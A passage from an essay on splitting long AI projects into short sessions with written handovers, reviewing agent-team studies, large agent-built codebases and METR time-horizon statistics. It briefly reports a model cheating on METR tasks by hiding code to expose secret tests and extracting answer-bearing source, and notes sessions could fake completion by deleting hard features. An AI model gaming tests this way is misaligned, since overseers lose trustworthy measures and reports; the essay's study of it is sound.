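*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into the smallest possible steps. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models could write out a full solution for five or six disks but almost never for many more.

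The researchers used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (small pieces of text), since either was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the system made all the moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

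Voting made this affordable. If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, always taking its first answer would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. By the paper's formula, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, provided errors on different attempts are independent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a task with *s* steps grows as *s* ln *s*, slightly faster than its length.

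But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because a vote counts only if every move in it is right. At one error in a thousand, the formula implies that asking each call for 1,000 moves would less than double the total cost, while asking for 10,000 would multiply it by more than ten thousand. Tempus has the same problem, since a piece of work is very unlikely to be finished if it is much longer than the usual gap between mistakes. The formula also underestimates the cost of longer pieces, because it assumes a fixed error rate and models tend to make more errors as their output gets longer.

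The Towers of Hanoi is close to the easiest possible case for bounded services. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, and they say they were testing execution rather than insight. The position of the disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next call needs, so the handover loses nothing. Each point has one right move, so the software can count matching answers, whereas two good plans for a clinical trial would never match word for word. The number of steps is also known in advance. A drug program as a whole has none of these features, though parts of one come close, such as checking thousands of patient records against a fixed list of entry criteria.

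The design also had no way to recover from a bad strategy. An agent that sees only one move can't notice that the whole approach is wrong, and a million such agents would still vote for the wrong moves. The researchers have begun to address this with agents that vote on how to split a problem as well as on the answers, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or none that anyone could practically find. Their experiment shows that very long execution doesn't require a persistent agent, but it offers almost no evidence about finding the steps, which is where Brooks and Newman expect trouble.

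### Single agents against teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested less tidy work, comparing one agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one design, the agents worked alone and pooled their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total budget, so the more a team used for messages, the less it had left for reasoning. The paper reports results for 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark.

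| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
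| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but results differed enormously between tasks. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each action changes what is possible next, and the teams divided the work poorly. One agent looked up a recipe that was available instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the last did anything necessary. Some of the loss therefore came from poor division of the work, but the messages also used up a budget that the agents needed for keeping track of the steps.

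Coordinators seem to have helped catch errors, which a later section mostly covers. Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right in 94% of cases on the two coding benchmarks, but the statistical term behind it was no longer significant under the paper's stricter tests. If the rule holds, teams will become less and less useful for short tasks as models get stronger.

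The single agent in these experiments was a bounded service. It received a task, used an average of about 4,800 tokens and stopped. The results suggest giving tightly connected steps to one session. They don't show that a long project needs a unified agent, because the experiments didn't test a series of sessions that pass work along over months. The fixed token budget also matters less in practice, since a company that wants a better financial analysis can pay for more tokens.

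Later work mostly agrees. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient team size. This measure is odd because total token use kept rising as teams grew. A customer pays for all the tokens, so extra agents were worthwhile only if they saved time or improved the result. The researchers then tried a structure based on Brooks's "surgical team," in which specialists work mainly through one coordinator. Its quality was competitive with that of other frameworks and it used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower.

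Developers divide work in a similar way in their own products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, found that seven have a coordinator that hands work to other agents. Most of these seven use it to explore a codebase in parallel, and seldom to write different parts of a program at the same time. Reading is easier to divide than writing because agents that only read files can't break each other's work.

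### How the three projects divide

A drug program has the clearest divisions between tasks. Laboratory tests, literature searches, patent checks, patient matching and most trial paperwork have clear inputs and results that people can check. Many can run in parallel, like parts of the financial analysis. Improving the molecule can't be divided by property, because a change that affects binding can also affect absorption and toxicity. One session should therefore see all the data for a family of compounds and propose the next batch. This task is still bounded, since it ends when the batch goes to the laboratory. Likewise, one session should choose a trial's dose, patients and measure of success. The hardest work to divide is finding rare connections across years, such as the early liver signal that explains a later trial result. Simon's rule that distant parts affect each other only through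 their averages fails here, because a single detail from one part of the program can matter in another, and a summary is likely to have omitted it.

The bank's software is easy to divide wherever an interface is settled. Separate sessions can write the login page, the monthly statements and the reports for regulators, with tests to check their work. The ledger, like household consumption, is connected to nearly everything else. Decisions about how it stores money, or what happens when a payment fails halfway, constrain the rest of the system for decades, so they need Brooks's architect. A single session could probably make most of them together at the start. The difficulty comes in year three, when a new product doesn't fit and a later session has to work out what it can change.

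A company is the hardest of the three to divide, even though most of its daily work, such as invoices, payroll, support requests and market reports, already comes in bounded tasks. The price affects how many people to hire, hiring affects what the firm can promise customers, and those promises limit the price. The company also rarely gets a clear signal that a single decision was right. If sales fall in October, the cause might be the price, a rival or a bad delivery in August, and the company can't change one thing at a time while holding everything else constant. A session could consider all of this together and recommend a plan for the quarter, but it would then have to rely on other sessions to notice and record the small signs that the plan is failing.

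## Handing work from one session to the next

A session that reviews a company's quarterly plan can use early signs of trouble that other sessions noticed only if those sessions wrote them down. A person who takes over a colleague's job can phone the colleague when the files don't make sense, but a new AI session can't ask the session that wrote its files, because that session has ended. The new session can ask the people in charge, but the time they spend answering counts against the services.

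### Ten minutes each

In late 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research group, put human programmers in roughly this position. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans 2020) describes how each volunteer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left it to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They passed on only their code and a shared document for notes. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both some insight and a working program. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Ought wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by cutting them into self-contained pieces, but its Relay app enforced only the time limit (Ought 2018), so players could divide the work however they liked.

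The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one player would have needed. That average is a little misleading because 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans also note that they did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and that players might have improved with practice. They conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem.

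The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and no one had fixed it when the last player finished. To find the mistake, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. On another problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, so the problem still counted as unsolved.

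One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading took the whole ten minutes. The best turns came when somebody had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that a player could do without understanding the whole problem. Players also started using brackets and strikethrough in their notes to show the next person what to skip, and on some problems they spent whole turns tidying up.

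An AI session reads much faster than these players did, so it would finish a ten-page document in seconds. The 41-player bug is more worrying for AI than reading time, because every player inherited code that looked finished and had little time to decide whether to trust it.

Longer explanations may not help either. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. The next person sometimes did worse when given a theory of why the tool worked, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. If that holds for drug research, a later session might do better with the raw measurements of family A breaking down in storage than with a confident explanation of the cause.

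### What a session reads and writes

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) sets out a handover method for AI sessions, based on the habits of human engineers. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) Without such a method, the model tended to attempt a whole application at once and run out of context partway through. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, lists what the first session does. It writes a script that starts the development environment, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features that the finished application should have. It then saves all of this in git, a tool that keeps every saved version of a codebase. Each later session goes through the same steps:

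1. Read the progress file and the git history to find out where things stand.
2. Pick one feature that doesn't work yet.
3. Build it and test it in a web browser, as a user would.
4. Save the code, mark the feature as passing and end.

Sessions may change only the marks in the feature list that show whether each feature passes. Otherwise, a session that got stuck could appear to finish by deleting the hard features. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because models are less likely to make casual edits to JSON than to ordinary text.

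This gives the project the stable units that Simon's watchmaker Hora had. If a session fails, the project loses only the work since the last save. The code preserves what the system does, and the git history preserves the order of the changes and some of the reasons for them. But these files have no obvious place for an approach that a session tried for an hour and dropped before saving anything, so the next session may well try it again.

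Anthropic has since dropped part of this method. Its model Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Summarizing the work and continuing in the same session didn't fix this, so fresh sessions with a written handover were essential. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.5, mostly stopped doing this, and that the scaffold then ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, one agent worked for over two hours on a simple music production program without having the job divided for it. The whole run took about four hours and cost about $124. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the same episode to warn that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out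 of date.

One argument for bounded services is that models work better in short sessions. That argument is getting weaker, but four hours is still very short compared with a drug program. Fresh sessions also require a handover file that makes sense to a reader who knows nothing else about the project, so people can check it more easily than a summary meant only for the run that wrote it.

### Longer builds

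Developers have used similar methods on much larger jobs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), by Wilson Lin of the code editor company Cursor, reports on a web browser that hundreds of agents wrote together. *Can AI Agents Build a Million‑Line Codebase in One‑Fifth the Time?* (Qborfy AI) summarizes OpenAI's account of an internal product with no human-written code, and InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk about OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT. The largest build is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Zhang described in *AI Completes a Formal Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Only 11 Days* (2026) for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

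| Build | Account | Duration | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini | Two weeks | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions, just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines that can compile Linux |
| Web browser | Lin | Close to a week | Hundreds of agents at a time, 10 million tool calls | Over a million lines, partly working |
| OpenAI internal product | Qborfy AI | Five months | Three engineers directing agents, 1,500 sets of changes | Over a million lines, in internal use |
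| ChatGPT advertising product | InfoQ | Six weeks | Engineers managing agents | A commercial product |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Zhang | 11 days | Dozens of agents at a time | 13 million lines, about 30,000 smaller theorems |

Carlini's simple scaffold ran each agent in a loop. Whenever a session ended, the loop started another in a clean environment with the same prompt. The new session copied the code, read the progress files that earlier sessions had kept, and chose a task. It claimed the task by saving a small text file named after the task. If another session had already claimed that task, git forced the new session to pick a different one. No agent was in charge, and most sessions took the next most obvious problem. A session stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

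The average session cost about $10 and accounts for about 50 lines of the finished compiler. At roughly ten tokens a line, less than 1% of the text the agents generated ended up in the compiler. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced. Carlini says the total cost was still a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

Carlini put most of his effort into the environment the agents worked in. He looked for good test suites and wrote new tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. He kept the tests' output short so that it wouldn't fill the context window. The agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a small sample. When they reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by compiling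 most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random part with the agents' own compiler, so that each agent had a different bug to find.

Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks against this and tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but didn't fully succeed. This looks like the kind of trouble Steve Newman predicted for projects where nobody builds up a feel for the whole. Carlini instead attributes it to the compiler nearly reaching the limits of the model's abilities, and we can't tell from his account which of them is right. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. According to the software blogger Simon Willison (2026), who quotes the review, Lattner was generally impressed but thought that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation.

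Cursor's first attempt with many agents was a bit like Carlini's, but it failed. Agents with equal roles shared one coordination file, and each had to lock it before writing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Carlini's agents claimed tasks with separate small files, which is probably part of why sixteen could work at once. Cursor's agents also avoided the hard tasks, because no agent was responsible for them.

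*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes the design that eventually worked. A root planner owns the whole goal and writes no code. It can create other planners for parts of the project, and workers carry out single tasks without knowing about the larger system. When a worker finishes, it writes a handover covering what it did, what it found, its concerns and any departures from the plan. The scaffold delivers this to the planner that set the task. This partly answers Newman's objection, because a worker that notices something odd can report it.

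The workers are bounded services, but the root planner is close to a persistent agent with a week-long job. It keeps receiving handovers and planning new work even after it thinks it has finished. Agents in the system summarize their own work when their context windows fill up, and they rewrite their notes instead of adding to them so old material doesn't pile up. In January Lin wrote that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to keep agents from drifting and getting tunnel vision.

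Nobody intervened for a week once the browser run began, but people had changed the instructions between runs. A vague instruction to implement the official web specifications had sent agents deep into rarely used features. Lin blames the original instructions for an early, simple version whose architecture couldn't grow into a full browser. A later run began a major restructuring that left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within days. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin told Willison in an interview that Cursor never meant it for production use.

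The two OpenAI projects lasted longer, but people were involved throughout. *Harness engineering guide*, a set of notes on OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods, describes engineers who set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. When an agent struggled, they worked out which tool or document was missing and had the agents add it to the codebase, so the record improved with each failure. The advertising product had several layers of tests, and people reviewed changes in batches, but the team still had trouble with sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. Both projects look like good examples of services under human direction. They are weaker evidence that records can replace memory, because three engineers who stay for five months can remember much that nobody wrote down.

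### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results, so translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, is a huge job. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to do this in 2024 and expected it to take ten years. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had finished the job in eleven days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude needed only limited human guidance.

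According to Zhang, the agents at first forgot what others had already finished and did it again, and some stopped cooperating. The researchers then used a tool called Prove2Me to give the agents a live list of finished and unfinished work so they could build on each other's results.

Of all these builds, the proof comes closest to compressing years of expert work into a series of handovers. Lean makes this much easier than it would otherwise be. Once it accepts a small theorem, a later session needs only the theorem's statement and doesn't have to recheck the proof. A mistake like the one that defeated the 41 relay players could survive only in a definition or a theorem's statement, because Lean can't check whether these mean what people intended. Claude also had a known route to follow. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that it followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's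 argument.

Nearly all the evidence about these builds comes from companies that sell the models or the tools. They published accounts of projects that went reasonably well, which give little idea of how many similar attempts failed. No one ran the same job with a single persistent agent for comparison. But the compiler, the browser code and the proof are public and other people can examine them, so it is hard to dispute that sessions with good records can do months or years of human work in certain fields. It is much less clear how often this works or what it would cost elsewhere. None of the builds lasted more than a few months, so they didn't test whether a record stays useful after the people around it have left.

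### Records of research

In a software project, the code is both the product and most of the record of the work, so a new session can read it and run it to see what it does. A research project produces conclusions, which a new session can't check by running them.

Kosmos, a research system released by Edison Scientific in late 2025, uses a more structured record. Given a research question and a dataset, it works for up to twelve hours, using around 200 short agent runs to analyze data or search the literature. The runs share their findings through a structured store that the company calls a world model, and later runs take their tasks from its current state. Independent scientists who checked Kosmos's reports judged about four in five statements accurate. If errors enter the store at a similar rate, later runs will build on quite a few of them, and nothing in the system is sure to reject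 them as Lean or a compiler test would. Twelve hours also leaves little time to discover that an early finding was wrong.

A drug program would have to keep such a store for ten years. Regulators already require companies to keep the raw data and reports from safety studies, but these rules cover what the company did and could easily leave out its reasons for rejecting family A. Storage is cheap, so the company could keep everything, including rejected plans and the critiques of them, but a later session would have to know what to look for. Sessions may be better than people at this search. When a puzzling result turns up in year eight, a company could have a hundred sessions re-read every animal study in the program for anything related to the liver. Few human teams would have time for that, and the person who half-remembers the year-two signal may have left.

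A handoff works only for things that somebody recorded, and someone has to keep the store usable. One reader of the relay experiment suggested that every few turns a player should only organize the notes, and a player replied that people had come up with this idea in at least one document. Carlini gave one agent the job of maintaining documentation. Whoever tidies the notes has to guess what will matter later and may guess wrong, so the store should probably keep the originals too.

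### When the record amounts to an agent

Goldhaber said afterwards that people play the relay game all the time. Someone who leaves a project for a week and comes back to it is in a relay with their past self. If a person's long project is partly a relay of this kind, a series of AI sessions with a good enough record might amount to a single agent, with a memory, a goal written into every prompt and a way to choose its next task, even though no session lasted longer than a few hours.

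Carlini's loop was fairly close to this. For two weeks, sessions worked towards the same goal, choosing their own tasks without anyone's approval. From the outside, they would be hard to distinguish from a single agent strongly motivated to write a compiler. But Carlini could have changed the goal in a text editor, and the next session would have followed the new version. He could also have given the files to another company's model. Both would be harder with an agent whose goal and plans exist only inside a continuous run.

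That advantage depends on who can write to the record. If sessions can edit their own instructions, one session's bad judgment can become an instruction to every later session, and the change may go unnoticed. Anthropic's rule that sessions may change only the pass marks in the feature list is a small protection against this.

In *Role Architectures*, Drexler treats stored memory as an exception to his usual arrangement, because tasks that share a lasting store are no longer independent trials. He accepts such a store when the task is focused, for example when an engineering design system adds reusable designs to a library. He thinks even broad stores of world knowledge could come from a series of bounded tasks that translate, compare and refine existing content. He requires that the contents be "substantially compositional and interpretable", meaning that they consist of separate descriptions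 that people can understand, unlike a model's parameters. People could then audit the source, content and use of a piece of knowledge.

He also worries about memory that nobody designed. In a footnote, he imagines companies whose systems read the internet and write text that people post online, where the same systems can read it. This would give the systems a lasting memory that no one had approved or could easily audit. A long project could acquire a similar memory if sessions began leaving remarks for later sessions in code comments or email drafts.

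Current handover records mostly satisfy Drexler's condition in principle, since they consist of code and ordinary language, but they can be very large. Cursor's agents saved around 1,000 changes an hour at their peak, and Zhang compares the Fermat proof to 160 long novels. A person can still read any part of the record, which is useful after something has gone wrong, but auditing all of it requires other AI systems to read it. The Fermat proof is an exception, because people who trust Lean need to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

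Drexler admits that readable memory may be difficult to achieve because of trade-offs between safety and capability, and says that the size of these trade-offs depends on methods nobody has yet explored. Readable memory could limit capability because some knowledge is hard to put into words. A note can warn programmers not to change the rounding code without running the tests for Kuwaiti dinars, but it can't easily pass on the sense, gained from a year of working on a bank's software, that a particular change is going to cause trouble. As a possible compromise, Drexler mentions memory made of numerical representations that people could still take apart and explain. This might hold more than words can, but it hasn't been invented yet.

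The alternative is continual learning, in which a model goes on adjusting its parameters after its release. A model that trained every night on the bank project's work could pick up patterns that never made it into the notes, which is what Newman says gets lost. But training on new material tends to damage what a network learned before. Developers can also improve the notes without changing the parameters. Anthropic describes a process it calls "dreaming", which helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes. Anthropic also points out that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it is clear what comes next. The drug company had the same problem with family A.

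If continual learning became reliable, it would strengthen the case for a persistent agent more than any of the builds above. The project would then depend on one particular set of parameters, which nobody could read and no other model could use. The company could save monthly copies and restore one if the model went wrong, but it would lose everything the model had learned since that copy, whereas somebody can delete a bad note from a written record and keep the rest.

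## Errors over long work and what checking can do

People can delete a bad note only after they notice it is bad, and by then a lot of later work may depend on it. So it matters how often sessions get their tasks wrong and how many of the wrong results get past the checks. Researchers have fairly good data on how often sessions get software tasks wrong, but much less on how many wrong results the checks miss.

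### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues there introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow worker can't distort much. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score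 the results. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. On this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the 2025 paper. It is the more useful figure for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it afterwards.

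### Growth since March 2025

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. In January 2026 METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 with Time Horizon 1.1. It still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the faster recent doubling comes from the choice of tasks, since the old set gives 165 and 109 days for those periods.

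Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later results from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

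In under three months the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by less than half. In January, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that guess was far too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she still did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the task set "nearly saturated", and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

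When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it excludes those runs, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

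METR's newest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons have continued to grow exponentially on work that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

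The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

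### What a horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can run by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon could mean two or three hours of running. METR's contractors also start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires. Somebody who had worked on the bank's software for a year would need much less time to do the same job.

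METR also doesn't count easily divided work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Steve Newman thought this kind of work would suffer most if split across separate sessions.

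A longer horizon lets one session handle a larger piece of tightly connected work. This helps a unified agent, which can go further by itself, but it also helps bounded services, which can divide a project into fewer pieces, with fewer handoffs where something can be lost. Every run in METR's test is a bounded service, with a limit on tokens and time. A longer horizon alone therefore favors neither approach.

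### A 2,000-hour project

If a system can do a day's work, why can't it do that twice and produce two days' work? The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put this question to METR's first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered with a constant hazard, meaning that the system runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task (counted in human time). With a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula is the one for radioactive decay:

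success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate. With a 16-hour horizon, a system would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about 14 minutes.

A 2,000-hour project is roughly a working year for one person. With a 16-hour horizon, the top of METR's reliable range, one unbroken run would last 125 half-lives and succeed with probability 2^(−125), or about one in 4 × 10^37.

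Suppose a planner cuts the same project into 500 four-hour tasks, with a perfect check after each one. A session gets a four-hour task right 84% of the time. When it fails, the scaffold discards the result and a fresh session tries again, so each task needs 1.19 attempts on average. Checking makes an otherwise impossible project feasible in about 2,380 hours of work, 19% more than if every first attempt succeeded.

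Real checks miss some faulty results, and the share they miss is the miss rate. Out of every 100 attempts at a four-hour task, about 84 are sound and 16 faulty. At a miss rate of 1%, the check accepts the 84 sound results and, on average, 0.16 of the faulty ones, so roughly one accepted task in 530 contains a hidden error. A project of 500 accepted tasks then has a 39% chance of containing no errors. At a miss rate of 10%, the same project contains about nine faulty tasks on average and has almost no chance of being free of error.

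| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Hours of work, perfect checks | Chance of no hidden error, 1% missed | Chance of no hidden error, 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 2,090 | 41% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 4 hours | 500 | 2,380 | 39% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 16 hours | 125 | 4,000 | 29% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 40 hours | 50 | 11,300 | 10% | 1 in 200 million |

Dividing the project into smaller tasks saves a lot of work at first, since a failed 40-hour task loses 40 hours of work. But once tasks are shorter than about a quarter of the horizon, dividing them further hardly changes the chance of finishing with no hidden errors, because the work produces about the same number of faults however people divide it. Even with infinitely small tasks and checks that miss only 1% of faults, that chance only reaches 42%. The project's total hazard, the number of faults to expect over its whole length,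 is 125 half-lives times 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), or about 87. The expected number of hidden errors is close to that total times the miss rate, so 0.87 when checks miss 1% of faults and 8.7 when they miss 10%.

For nine in ten projects with four-hour tasks to finish with no missed faults, the checks could miss only about one fault in 900. A longer horizon could also achieve this by reducing the number of faults. A horizon of 160 hours would help about as much as checks that miss a tenth as many faults.

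The calculation is unfair to unified agents in one respect. A persistent agent would get the same numbers if it saved its work every four hours, submitted it to the same checks and went back to the last good version after a failure. The gains come from the checks and the return to a saved state, and Ord's formula gives no reason to prefer a fresh session over a returning one. Bounded services do have these practices built in, since each session ends by handing something over. Their retries also don't start from a context full of the reasoning that went wrong, but a returning agent has the advantage of remembering what it tried.

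Another option is to wait for a unified agent's horizon to grow. The agent would need a horizon of 2,000 hours, about seven doublings from 16 hours, to have a 50% chance of finishing the project in one run. At METR's three doubling times, that would take between 1.7 and 3.7 years, if the trend held for task lengths that nobody can yet measure.

The figures also leave out the work of checking. The version with four-hour tasks needs about 595 attempts, so a person who spent half an hour checking each one would need about 300 hours. With one-hour tasks, checking would take over 1,000 hours, unless smaller tasks were also quicker to check. Splitting work into small tasks is therefore practical mainly where software does the checking.

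### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. The blogger Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number to Ord's formula, a shape *k*:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people, and noted that METR's logistic curve fits about equally well. Ord had already noticed that people succeeded half the time at tasks of about an hour and a half, yet completed more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, where a constant hazard predicts under 1%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that AI agents do better on very long tasks than his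 formula implies, and worse on short ones. The table of Opus 4.6's horizons fits this, since its logistic curve gives about a 66% success rate at four hours and Ord's original formula gives 79%.

If the risk really does fall within a task, this is probably the best statistical argument for a persistent agent. Each fresh session would start again at the most dangerous point, and a finely divided project would consist of nothing but beginnings. The effect on the 2,000-hour project is large. These are the chances of ending with no hidden error when checks miss 1% of faults and the horizon is 16 hours:

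| Length of each task | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Rising risk (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | 41% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 17% | 39% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 29% | 29% | 29% |

Even so, a falling risk wouldn't rescue the unbroken run. Its chance improves from 2^(−125) to about one in 280,000.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve can't show whether the risk falls. If each task has its own constant risk, but some tasks are harder than others, most of the long tasks that agents complete will be easy. The risk will then seem to fall with length even though it stays constant within each task. Zhao proves that the usual curves are compatible with a constant or even a rising risk. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show whether the task is hard or the agent was unlucky.

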